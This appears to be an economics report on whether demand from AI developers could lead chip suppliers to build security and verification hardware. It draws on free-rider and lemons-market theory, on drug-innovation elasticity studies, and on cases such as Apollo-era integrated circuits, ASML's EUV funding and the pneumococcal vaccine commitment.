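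Even a feature that benefits only developers may go unbuilt if developers who don't pay for it also benefit. Suppose five developers each value a verification device at $40 million, and it costs $150 million to design. Inspectors need to examine the design, so the supplier will publish it, and any developer can then have the device made at negligible cost. No developer will pay for the design alone, even though all five would be better off if each paid $30 million.

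| Developers who pay | Each pays | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $30 million | $10 million | – |
| 4 | $37.5 million | $2.5 million | $40 million |
| 3 | $50 million | $10 million loss | $40 million |
| 1 | $150 million | $110 million loss | $40 million |

Each developer does best if it is the only one that doesn't pay. If two developers don't pay, the other three would lose money by going ahead, so nobody gets the device.

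A joint purchasing contract might bind each of five developers to pay $30 million toward a $150 million device, but only if all five sign. A developer that refuses then seems to give up its own $10 million gain. But the threat to cancel is not very believable, because the other four would still gain $2.5 million each by buying the device without it. A device that cost $170 million would be easier to fund, because four developers would have to pay $42.5 million each, more than the $40 million it is worth to each of them. All five would therefore know that their signatures were essential.

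Developers can also lie about how much they want the device. A developer that claims to value it at only $10 million might persuade the others to pay $35 million each. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree on, too.

The negotiations would be unnecessary if one developer valued the device enough to pay for it alone. A developer that valued it at $160 million would do so if it didn't mind helping its rivals. But if it lost $5 million in competitive advantage for each of the four rivals that used the device, the device would be worth only $140 million to it, and it would not buy.

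Joint purchasing also fails to account for the device's value to the public. If the device cost $250 million, the developers would turn it down even if it were worth $500 million to everyone else. Only a subsidy or a legal duty would then get it built.

### Security that buyers cannot judge

A chip's speed is easy to measure, but its resistance to attack is very hard to measure. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't, bad products can drive good ones off the market. Anderson's version has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average value, $2,000, so the owners of good cars won't sell. Once buyers notice that they are getting only bad cars, the price drops to $1,000.

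A supplier of tamper-resistant chips would face the same problem as the owner of a good used car, since a competitor could make the same claim for a cheaper design. The sign of this problem is that prices do not reflect the strength of the protection, and buyers go by the supplier's name. Anderson notes that managers often buy from big suppliers even when they know the products are second-rate, because nobody gets fired for it.

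The usual remedy is independent evaluation, but its value depends on who pays. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for rating computer security, the government evaluated products because it was going to rely on them. Under the European scheme that followed, and later the international Common Criteria, suppliers paid for their own evaluations and could shop around for the evaluator that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought that the Common Criteria had worked well in none of them. A buyer that pays for its own evaluation has no reason to choose a lenient evaluator, but other buyers may then use the results for free.

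Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security are often as ignorant as buyers, so Akerlof's theory does not apply. Another part of Anderson's paper lends this some support. It imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, and so has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, but his own assumptions imply a tenth of that, which makes the defender's position worse.)

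If sellers don't know how secure their products are, buyers can learn very little from a warranty or a high price. Evaluators have to find out how secure the products are themselves, which is more expensive than checking a supplier's claims. One solution is to make the critical part of the system so small that testers can find most of its bugs, as designers try to do with a root of trust. Anderson doubted that software companies would do much of this, because a minimal core makes applications harder to write.

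### Features that depend on other adopters

Some features are worth little until other firms have them too. Suppose each of ten clouds could pay $5 million to produce attestations in a common format, and would gain $1 million for every other cloud that did the same, because inspectors and customers would need only one procedure. If all ten adopt it, each comes out $4 million ahead. If only three have adopted it, the next one to join loses $2 million. The clouds could go years without a common format, although all would prefer one. Anderson points out that credit cards, which were useful only where both shoppers and shops had adopted them, took almost two decades to catch on.

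Some firms say they will support a format once others do. A standards body can help by getting them to commit together, but agreement takes time, and a firm with its own format has a reason to delay. According to Anderson, companies often choose an obscure design of their own over a standard, well-tested one to make it harder for customers to leave.

A dominant supplier could establish a common format by putting it into every chip. In Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, the owner of a network can set prices that get everybody to join, but a profit-maximising owner considers the network's benefits only to marginal users. Tan and Wright (2018) showed that Weyl had misstated the formulas comparing the owner's prices with the ideal ones. Properly interpreted, his results explain the owner's incentive to change a price slightly, not how far the final price is from the ideal. That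 incentive is still enough to cause concern, because a supplier could get every cloud to use the same format but choose one that suits its least demanding customers, or one that only its own verification service can read.

### Customers who would pay to avoid the feature

Some buyers may want a discount to accept a safety feature. They may worry that it will slow their work, leak their secrets or let somebody switch off their chips, and foreign buyers may object to a feature that tracks where their chips are. These worries have some basis, because customers have paid for security hardware that worked against them before. Anderson describes printers that used security chips to detect another company's toner cartridge and then quietly printed at a lower resolution.

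The supplier in the earlier example sells 5 million chips and brings in $150 million by enabling a security feature in software for the buyers who want it. If buyers of another million chips would accept the feature only with a $200 discount per chip, the supplier gives up $200 million. It then loses $50 million by putting the feature in every chip, even if the design costs nothing.

Suppliers may also leave out security to please other firms whose products make theirs more valuable. According to Anderson, Microsoft shipped early versions of Windows with little security because compulsory protections would have made work harder for application developers. Signs of this pressure include requests for an "off" switch and advertisements that promise a product without a security feature.

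Offering the switch is a remedy with little downside for confidential computing, since a customer that turns it off mainly loses its own protection. A switch on a usage meter could defeat the meter's purpose, because the customers most eager to turn it off may be the ones an inspector most wants to check. A law could require the meter in every chip, but some buyers would then turn to foreign suppliers or keep their old chips longer.

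### Building in-house

A buyer that can't persuade a supplier to build the hardware can build it itself or buy a firm that does, which economists call vertical integration. This is mainly a remedy for hold-up, since a firm has no reason to force down the price it pays itself. Klein and colleagues (1978) assume that the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of integration as a product becomes more specialised. If so, buyers should tend to make very specialised parts themselves and buy ordinary ones. An in-house designer can also ignore the marginal buyer, and knows more about the quality of its own work than an outside customer would.

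The main drawback for a developer that designs its own chip is the loss of scale. If a feature costs $100 million to design, a supplier that sells 5 million chips can recover the money at $20 a chip. A developer that uses 200,000 chips would have to spend $500 a chip, and would also have to get the rest of the chip designed. It would still depend on a foundry and a memory maker, either of which may be sold out or reluctant to invest in a part for one customer.

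Vertical integration is least helpful for verification. A developer may trust its own enclosure to protect its models, but a rival or a foreign government has good reason to doubt a usage meter designed by the firm whose usage it measures. An outside evaluator could examine the meter, but a developer that chooses and pays the evaluator can shop around for a lenient one, as suppliers did under the Common Criteria.

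## Statistical studies of demand and invention

Sales and inventions often rise together, but this alone doesn't show that demand led to the inventions, because a good invention also creates demand. Suppose a chip designer adds stronger encryption and then sells a lot of chips to banks. The sales figures don't show whether the designer added it because banks wanted it or whether banks became interested only afterwards. A scientific advance can also make sales and inventions rise together, by making a product both cheaper to invent and more attractive to buy.

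Economists try to get around this by finding a change in demand that the inventors didn't cause, such as an ageing population or a new insurance scheme. They check whether invention increased more in the markets that grew than in the others. They usually report the result as an elasticity, the percentage by which invention rises when the market grows by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means that invention grows in proportion to the market, and 0 means that demand has no effect.

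Comparing large markets with small ones at a single moment isn't enough to show that demand drives invention. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* that some diseases may be easier to invent drugs for, which produces both more drugs and more revenue. Following a whole industry over time has a similar weakness, because a breakthrough in laboratory methods may coincide with rising demand. Filson and colleagues put more trust in studies that follow many types of drug over the years and compare each type with its own past.

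Much of the best evidence comes from medicines, because regulators record new drugs and each drug treats a known group of patients. A security feature in a chip usually has no sales figures of its own. Drug elasticities can't be applied directly to chips, but the drug studies give some idea of how strongly and how early profit-seeking inventors respond to demand.

### Ageing Americans and new drugs

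Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers as their change in demand. They sorted drugs into 33 types and worked out from a survey in the late 1990s how much each age group spent on each type. They then calculated

**potential market for a type of drug = sum over age groups of (share of income the group spends on it × the group's total income)**

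They kept the spending shares fixed, so this figure changed only when an age group's size or income changed. A successful new drug could not enlarge its own potential market by leading people to spend more. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the baby boomers moved from the under-30 group into the 30-to-60 group, so the potential market shrank for drugs used by the younger group and grew for drugs used by the older one.

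Acemoglu and Linn counted the drugs that American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000, in five-year periods. The data include 2,203 drugs that were not generic copies, of which 442 contained an active ingredient new to the American market. When the potential market grew by 1%, approvals rose by 3.8% for non-generic drugs and by 3.5% for drugs with new ingredients. Allowing for public research funding hardly changed these estimates. But the estimate for non-generic drugs fell to 1.8% when every type of drug counted equally, and to 1.7% when they left out antibiotics. Neither lower estimate is clearly different from zero.

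Drug companies seem to have acted well before the demand arrived. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and approvals of drugs with new ingredients were more closely related to the size of the market five years later than to its current size. Acemoglu and Linn infer that research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead. In their model, companies would not start much earlier than necessary, because a competitor might overtake them before the market grows. The age of a population is unusually easy to forecast, since everyone who will be 50 in ten years is already 40. A chip designer has much less information for forecasting how many developers will want a usage meter in 2036.

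These estimates describe how companies divided their research among types of drug, which can be very different from how much research they did in total. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for changes common to all types, the estimate for non-generic drugs dropped from 3.8% to 0.2%. Other changes over those 30 years probably explain part of the drop. But the comparison suggests that inventors move towards markets that grow faster than others, and may respond much less when all markets grow at once, as the markets for most AI chip features have.

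### A smaller estimate from 14 countries

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much lower elasticity of 0.23. They used sales figures from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007 to estimate what each new drug would earn over its life. Because new drugs themselves add to revenue, they used only the differences in revenue that they could predict from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases.

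At that elasticity, companies bring out one more new drug for every $2.5 billion of additional lifetime revenue. Dubois and colleagues compared this with other researchers' estimates that inventing a drug costs $800 million to $1 billion. If production, distribution and marketing take about half of revenue, a new drug has to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even, which is fairly close to $2.5 billion.

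They offer several reasons why a market twice as large does not get twice as many drugs. Researchers may use up the easy discoveries or duplicate each other's work. Competition also lowers prices. In a simple version of their model, the number of drugs rises with the square root of potential demand, so four times as many patients support only twice as many drugs.

Dubois and colleagues contrast their elasticity of 0.23 with Acemoglu and Linn's earlier estimate of 4, which they find implausible because it seems to imply that inventing gets cheaper as companies do more of it. But the 4 is measured against the potential market, and actual markets changed by more. Between 1980 and 2000, the use of a type of drug rose by about 4% for every 1% rise expected from the ageing of the population alone. Measured against actual use, Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity is about 1, so the two studies differ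 by a factor of about four instead of seventeen. However, this adjustment may bring back the reverse causation that the potential market was meant to exclude, because people may have used more of a drug type after better drugs of that type came out.

The studies' estimates are closer in dollars. Acemoglu and Linn roughly estimated that one additional drug followed about $1.5 billion of additional sales over 15 years, compared with $2.5 billion in the later study. The comparison is loose because Acemoglu and Linn's count includes new versions of old ingredients, which are easier to develop.

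### Patients with and without money

Government policy can change demand more suddenly than ageing does. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. The first, in 1986, reduced costs for the makers of some vaccines by creating a fund to insure them against lawsuits. The other two increased demand. In 1991, the public health authorities recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, agreed to pay for flu vaccination. As Acemoglu and Linn report, companies then started more clinical trials of vaccines against the diseases concerned. Dubois and colleagues give the elasticity as 2.75.

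Medicare began to subsidise prescription drugs more widely in 2006. *Market Size and Innovation* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, 2013) compares drugs that older people use a lot with drugs they use less, and finds that early-stage trials rose by about 2.8% for each 1% of market growth. According to an extract on the blog Healthcare Economist, the effect was stronger for "protected classes", in which Medicare's insurers have to cover nearly every drug. Companies were presumably more confident that somebody would pay for these drugs.

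A larger number of users is not enough to increase research if they bring in little money. In the 2010s, the Affordable Care Act extended Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more Americans. Medicaid pays much lower prices for drugs than other insurers do. According to Marginal Revolution's *Supply is elastic, installment #6437* (2025), Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern (2022) found that the expansion raised revenue only modestly and did not lead to more investment in research. This supports Mowery and Rosenberg's view that only demand backed by money should count. Similarly, suppliers may have little reason to invest in tamper-resistant chips if AI developers say they want them but won't pay more for them.

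Higher revenue can also increase research even if the supplier learns nothing about what customers want. In the model that Filson and colleagues use, a company adds to its research budget until the last dollar raises its expected future profit by only a dollar. Current profits also increase research if the company's own cash is cheaper than borrowed money, and the company can spend that cash on any project. The Medicare subsidy raised both current and expected revenue, so the extra cash may have paid for some of the additional trials. Most AI chip revenue now goes to firms that are hardly short of money for research, so more sales would have to increase their research mainly by changing how much they expect to sell in the future.

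### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it counts | Increase when the market grows by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn, potential market | Non-generic drugs approved | 3.8% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, adjusted to actual use | Non-generic drugs approved | About 1% |
| Dubois and colleagues | New active ingredients on sale | 0.23% |
| Finkelstein | Vaccines on sale | 2.75% |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Early-stage trials | 2.8% |

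The number of trials probably responds more strongly to the market than the number of finished drugs does. A company can start a trial as soon as the market looks better, but the extra trials may test weaker candidates that fail more often. Vaccines and drugs also have different development and approval costs. A study of the United States alone covers the country with the highest profit margins, whereas Dubois and colleagues include countries with lower prices.

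Filson and colleagues reviewed the drug studies and settled on a long-run elasticity of 0.25 to 1.5 for American revenue, meaning that a 10% fall in revenue would reduce invention by 2.5% to 15%. They accept that a reasonable sceptic could question every estimate, and that no single elasticity applies everywhere because the response varies with the size of the price change and the cost of development. The full effect could take decades to measure, since each generation of drugs changes the profits available to the next.

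Elasticities are also of little use for products that nobody sells yet, because a 10% increase on zero sales is still zero. The drug estimates may therefore be a fair guide to whether suppliers would improve confidential computing as its market grew, but they are poor evidence about whether anybody would build the first tamper-resistant usage meter.

### Which firms respond

Some suppliers respond to demand much more than others. In *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues studied all of French manufacturing. For each exporter, they measured changes in foreign demand that the firm could not have caused, such as an economic boom in a country it sold to. Such a boom is close to a random increase in the firm's market.

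When foreign demand rose, firms at all levels of productivity immediately sold more and hired more people. They also patented more, but only after three to five years, and the whole increase came from firms that were already more productive before demand rose. The researchers argue that a larger market makes an invention worth more to every firm but also attracts new competitors, who take so much business from the less productive firms that inventing is no longer profitable for them.

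If the same applies to AI hardware, higher demand would mostly lead the strongest chip designers to invent more, and weaker suppliers might not respond even if they were more willing to build what a developer asked for. The delay of three to five years is also longer than the gap between generations of AI chips, so a developer that judged a supplier by its next chip would probably give up too early. However, the study measures demand for everything a firm exports and doesn't show whether buyers had asked for anything in particular.

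### Energy prices and appliances

Energy efficiency, like safety, is a secondary quality that buyers may or may not pay for, since people buy an air conditioner to keep cool. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied how such appliances changed over several decades. According to Acemoglu and Linn's summary, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears, an American department store, became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly any more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990 it became much more efficient, while its cost hardly changed. Newell and colleagues attributed this shift to higher energy prices.

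This is close to Hicks's prediction that inventors economise on whatever has become more expensive. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, found a similar pattern in American patents, with more energy-saving inventions when energy prices were high. The quality of earlier inventions in the same field also had a strong effect, so inventors needed earlier work to build on as well as an incentive.

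Energy prices may not be the only reason air conditioners became more efficient. The federal government began to require efficiency labels in this period, and Newell and colleagues found that energy prices had a stronger effect on which models were on sale once appliances carried the labels. Buyers still have trouble comparing the tamper resistance of chips, so their demand might influence suppliers more once there is a trustworthy rating.

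### Products that pay off late

Demand that is years away may influence companies less than demand that arrives soon. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines why companies run so many more trials for advanced cancers than for early ones, and so few for prevention. To show that a drug prolongs life, researchers usually have to wait until some patients die, which takes far longer if the cancer is at an early stage. A patent's term starts when the company applies for it, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Investors may also be impatient.

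In blood cancers, regulators had accepted earlier signs of success, such as the disappearance of cancer cells, and the bias against slower diseases was weaker. Patients with other cancers presumably wanted to live just as much, but companies had to wait longer to prove that a treatment helped them do so.

Hardware for verifying an AI treaty has a similar problem, because its main customers may appear only after governments sign one. An agreed set of laboratory tests could help, as the earlier signs did in blood cancer. A supplier could then show that its device worked and perhaps get paid for it before any government relied on it.

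### From customers to suppliers

*Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023) came closer to the situation of AI developers by following demand up the supply chain. Hötte studied 307 American manufacturing industries at five-year intervals from 1977 to 2012, mapping which industries bought from each other and which cited each other's patents. She tested whether supplier industries patented more in the five years after their important customers had grown, counting a customer industry as important if it provided at least 5% of the supplier's revenue.

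For each 1% of growth in customers' output, the estimated increase in an industry's patents was less than 0.01%, statistically no different from zero. Growth in the industry's own sales had no clear effect on its patents either. Patents in the industries it drew knowledge from mattered much more. When these rose by 1%, the industry's own patents rose by roughly 0.3% to 0.5% in the following period. Computing and electronics provided some of the strongest evidence for this technology push.

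The semiconductor industry, for example, ranked third in patents around 1980 and first around 1990, but it didn't reach the top ten by output until about 2000. The inventions seem to have come before the large market.

Hötte tested whether invention followed past growth in demand, but drug companies invented ahead of the demand they expected. If chip firms did the same, their patents would appear before the sales that motivated them, and the data would look like technology push. Her method also uses earlier values of each variable to separate cause from effect, and the standard test she reports casts doubt on whether those values can do so.

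Suppliers may also respond to particular customers even when a study finds no effect across whole industries. These data treat semiconductors as one industry, so they would not show a chip designer moving half its engineers from speed to security if the number of patents stayed the same. Hötte notes that Taalbi (2020) found an effect of demand using data on finished products and the industries that used them, rather than patent citations. Her own estimates for the industries that patent most are mixed, with weak evidence that some of them invented more as they became more important suppliers.

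In *Corporate Innovation Along the Supply Chain*, Chu, Tian and Wang (2019) studied suppliers whose major customers had moved their headquarters. Suppliers patented more when the customer moved closer. These moves are useful for research because the suppliers didn't choose them. They probably improved communication more than they increased sales, since a customer doesn't necessarily buy more from a supplier just because it is nearby. The result fits von Hippel's view that users have knowledge that suppliers need. An AI developer may therefore get more by lending its security engineers to a chip designer than by adding another requirement to a purchase order.

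*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways for a buyer to ask for inventions. In a programme of small research contracts, the US Air Force traditionally described the technology it wanted and invited firms to propose a way to make it. It later added open competitions, in which firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force might need. The study compares firms that narrowly won a contract with firms that narrowly missed one, since these should otherwise be alike. Winning an open contract made a firm more likely to later raise venture capital and sell its technology to the military, while winning a traditional contract had no measurable effect on either.

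This suggests that a supplier given a very detailed specification by a developer may build exactly what it describes and find that nobody else wants it. But the two kinds of competition attracted different firms, and the contracts paid for research rather than finished products. A developer that promised to buy 100,000 chips with a specified feature would be offering a deal worth much more than a small research contract.

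### What patents and trials miss

Counting patents gives equal weight to a breakthrough and a trivial improvement unless the researcher weights them, usually by how often later patents cite them. Firms also take out patents to protect old inventions or to defend themselves against lawsuits. They keep other inventions secret, and in security hardware that secrecy can be part of the product. Patent counts can also miss open designs for a root of trust, because contributors may publish them without patenting anything.

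Matching patents to industries introduces further errors. The fastener, button and pin industry ranks among the ten most inventive in America throughout Hötte's data. She attributes this to the table that converts patent classes into industries. The table links this industry to almost 50 classes, about five times the average.

Patents measure new ideas better than they measure the use of old ones. Several safety features would need no new idea, only a supplier willing to put a known circuit into a chip, switch on one that is already there, or write firmware for it. Customer demand could lead suppliers to do this without producing any new patents. Hötte's results are therefore compatible with customers having a good deal of influence over which known features suppliers include.

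Clinical trials are closer to a product than patents are, but they measure effort, and many of them fail. Even a count of approved drugs leaves out how much good each drug does. Dubois and colleagues point out that the first treatment for a disease may save many more lives than the fifth. In a similar count of safety products, a supplier that responded to demand with five slightly different telemetry dashboards would score higher than one that built a single sound usage meter.

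### When other people get the benefit

In most of these studies, the person who uses the invention also benefits from it. Patients want to get well, and the owner of an efficient air conditioner gets a lower electricity bill. The findings therefore apply fairly well to hardware that protects a developer's own models. They apply much less well to hardware that mainly reassures a regulator or protects strangers, because the market sizes that the researchers measured don't include that kind of benefit.

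Malaria is medicine's extreme case of enormous need and a small market. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on it because the people who suffer from it can't pay much. Vaccines are an intermediate case, since a vaccinated person also protects others. In Finkelstein's study, demand for vaccines increased after public authorities recommended one vaccine and paid for another. She did not test whether parents and patients would have created the same market without those measures.

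Antibiotics have a similar gap between private and public value, partly because doctors should hold a new one in reserve to prevent resistance, which limits sales. Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, studied an American law that roughly doubled how long the makers of certain antibiotics were free from competition. Development of these antibiotics increased at several stages compared with drugs that the law did not cover. Inventors therefore responded to a larger reward even where ordinary sales had rewarded them too little. But the larger reward came from the law, and nothing in the result suggests that buyers would have raised their own payments to match what antibiotics are worth to everyone else.

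Governments, too, can be reluctant to pay for benefits to others. Dubois (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective*, emphasises that countries free-ride on one another when paying for drug research, because a drug partly funded by one country's high prices also treats patients elsewhere. He concludes that countries need to cooperate to keep drug research going. Governments, like developers, would be tempted to let others pay for a verification device.

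## Cases in which buyers committed money before the product existed

Sales figures are of little use for studying products that nobody sells yet, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. In the four cases below, buyers committed money to a technology before it was ready for large-scale use. Some ordered it in bulk, some paid for research, and some promised to pay once it worked. The effect of each commitment depends on what the suppliers would have done without the money.

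### Integrated circuits for missiles and spacecraft

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby built the first at Texas Instruments in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild designed a version that was easier to manufacture. Neither man was filling a military order. Fairchild had circuits on the market by 1961, but few customers had a reason to buy them. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first circuits were slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as separate transistors that could do the same job.

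Designers of missiles and spacecraft cared more about weight and power than about price. In 1961, Harvey Cragon of Texas Instruments built the US Air Force a demonstration computer that used 587 integrated circuits in place of 8,500 transistors and other parts. The next year, NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use Fairchild's circuits. The Air Force soon chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes a researcher who credits these two decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production.

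Both agencies committed themselves by designing machines that needed the new circuits, so a failure could have delayed a missile or a Moon landing. Neither promised the industry a fixed sum. They also knew exactly which circuits they wanted. Apollo's computer used many copies of one standard logic circuit, while Minuteman II needed custom designs. In the autumn of 1962, Texas Instruments won a contract to develop and produce 13 of these designs, work that the Computer History Museum describes as the industry's first major custom design programme.

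History of Computer Communications, a website on the early computer industry, reproduces sales figures that it credits to the economist Richard Nelson. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Year | All sales of integrated circuits | Sales to the US government | Government share | Sales to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | – |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $1 million |
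| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $130 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $197 million |

Prices fell steeply over the same period. MIT, which designed the Apollo computer, paid $1,000 per circuit in its first order and $15 in 1963, when it was buying lots of 3,000, according to an article reposted in an online discussion, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*. By 1969 the basic circuits cost $1.58. The article is a weak source, and it gives the government's share in 1963 as 85%, against 94% in the table. The first price probably exaggerates the fall, since small early orders are usually expensive, but the price still fell by about 90% from 1963 to 1969.

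The government probably brought forward mass production of the circuits, though it clearly didn't cause their invention. In 1962 nobody else was buying, and the manufacturers needed large orders to learn how to make the circuits cheaply. Commercial customers arrived as the price fell, and without the missile and the spacecraft they would presumably have arrived later.

Few commercial buyers would have done the same. Leslie Berlin, a Silicon Valley historian quoted in FedTech, says the Defense Department "was willing to pay almost anything" for a light, reliable circuit.

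### ASML's customers pay for its research

ASML is the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. In 2012 it was developing machines that used extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer patterns because its wavelength is very short. That July it invited its largest customers to help pay for the work, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed.

The three chipmakers promised ASML €1.38 billion over five years for research on EUV and on machines for 450-millimetre wafers, which would hold more than twice as many chips as the usual 300-millimetre ones. They also bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion, but ASML returned that money to its other shareholders (ASML, 2012). The €5.2 billion total therefore makes the programme look larger than it was, since only about a quarter of it went to research. TSMC, for example, committed €276 million to research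 and €838 million to a 5% stake.

A customer that pays for research risks getting nothing for its money. The shares offset some of that risk because their value would rise if EUV succeeded, even if the customer's rivals bought most of the machines. But they could also have given one customer influence over ASML, which had to remain acceptable to all three competitors. ASML's terms therefore made the shares non-voting except in unusual circumstances and barred any customer from owning more than 19.9% of the company for six years.

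The chipmakers could say precisely what they needed because they already ran factories full of ASML's older machines. They cared about the sharpness of the image, how accurately one layer lined up with the next, and how many wafers a machine could process in an hour. In October 2012, ASML reported that its newest EUV machine met customers' requirements for image and alignment but was still too slow because its light source was too weak. ASML agreed that month to buy Cymer, a maker of light sources, and said the customers' programme had made the purchase easier.

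ASML expected both EUV and the larger wafers in the second half of the decade. EUV arrived on time, and chipmakers were using it in mass production by 2019. ASML paused work on the larger wafers in 2013, after its customers had lost interest in building factories to use them, and the wafers never reached production. The same three buyers had paid for both technologies under the same programme, so their money did not guarantee a product.

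EUV would probably have arrived without the customers' money. ASML had been working on it for years and had already built a first generation of machines, and the programme's stated purpose was to speed up the work that followed. Nobody can say how much the money sped it up, because there is no comparison case in which ASML went without it.

ASML said the technologies would benefit the entire industry, so chipmakers that paid nothing would benefit as well. Intel, TSMC and Samsung contributed anyway because each could expect to earn back its money by making better chips.

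### The commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product is ready, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a stated specification. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, where it addresses two problems. Drug companies expected little revenue from these vaccines because the countries that needed them were poor. They also feared that once they had paid for the research, aid agencies would press for a price close to the cost of production.

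The first commitment of this kind was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that is the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Gavi's *How it works* and Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, set out the rules:

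1. A published profile lists what the vaccine has to do, including which strains it must cover. An independent committee decides whether a vaccine meets it.
2. A manufacturer signs a ten-year contract to supply a certain number of doses a year for no more than $3.50 each.
3. In return, it gets a share of the $1.5 billion. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a manufacturer that commits to 50 million gets a quarter of the fund, or $375 million.
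4. It receives this money as a top-up on the first doses it sells, and afterwards gets only the capped price.
5. Governments decide whether to order the vaccine and pay a small part of the price, and Gavi pays the rest.

In 2010, the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year, which entitled each to $225 million in top-up payments. Boston Consulting Group's 2015 evaluation, *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, reports that the top-up applied to the first 21% of doses in each contract. The top-up was about $3.50 a dose and the price was capped at $3.50, so the companies received about $7 a dose at first and $3.50 later. If countries bought all 300 million doses in a contract at the capped price, the company would receive $1.275 billion over ten years, or an average of $4.25 a dose.

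But nobody had promised to buy all those doses. The evaluators call the purchase guarantee in the contracts "minimal". The companies relied mostly on the expectation that countries would want the vaccine and Gavi would keep funding it.

#### Why the subsidy depended on capacity

A simpler promise might not have led to larger factories. Suppose donors put $100 million in a fund and pay a single manufacturer $5 a dose until the money runs out. The manufacturer would need at least ten years to collect it all with a factory that makes 2 million doses a year, or about half as long with one twice the size. But if the manufacturer earns interest on the unspent money, it loses nothing by waiting and has no reason to build the larger factory.

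Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, prove this result in a formal model. This is partly why they favour the rule Gavi adopted, which gives a manufacturer more of the fund only if it commits to supply more doses. They had served on the expert group that helped design the scheme, so they aren't neutral judges of it.

Their model also separates products close to completion from distant ones. If a vaccine is nearly finished, the remaining problem is mostly how much of it to make. If it is far off, the subsidy has to pay for research too, and nobody can yet write a complete specification. A company might then produce something that meets every written requirement but is no use to patients. Making countries pay a small share, which Kremer and colleagues describe as a "kill switch", gives them a way to refuse such a product.

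#### What the scheme achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and Gavi's suppliers were distributing more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues report that by 2020 the vaccines had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccines might have reached the same children without the commitment, so these figures don't isolate its effect.

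Critics mainly object that the donors chose a product that was nearly finished. In *Gavi must stop giving millions in subsidies to Pfizer and GSK* (2020), the MSF Access Campaign, the medicines-policy arm of Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. It regards most of the money as a subsidy to the two companies, which had received more than $1.2 billion from the fund by the time the piece appeared.

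Boston Consulting Group's evaluation largely confirms the facts behind this objection. GSK's and Pfizer's new vaccines were in late development when the donors chose the disease in 2006, and both would have reached the market anyway. GSK had already invested in a factory. Pfizer's older vaccine had sales of nearly $2 billion a year, and the company wanted the new one for adults and middle-income countries. The evaluators concluded that the commitment had "very little influence" on the speed of research.

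The subsidy does appear to have affected supply. Both companies expanded production further to serve Gavi's countries and worked on multi-dose vials, which are easier to keep cold and cheaper per dose. The evidence for the expansion comes mainly from press reports and interviews with the manufacturers, who had reason to speak well of the subsidy. But the expansion is consistent with the terms of the subsidy, which paid companies for the doses they promised.

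Kremer and colleagues admit that they cannot validly determine what would have happened without the commitment. Instead, they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi supported in the same period without such a commitment. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

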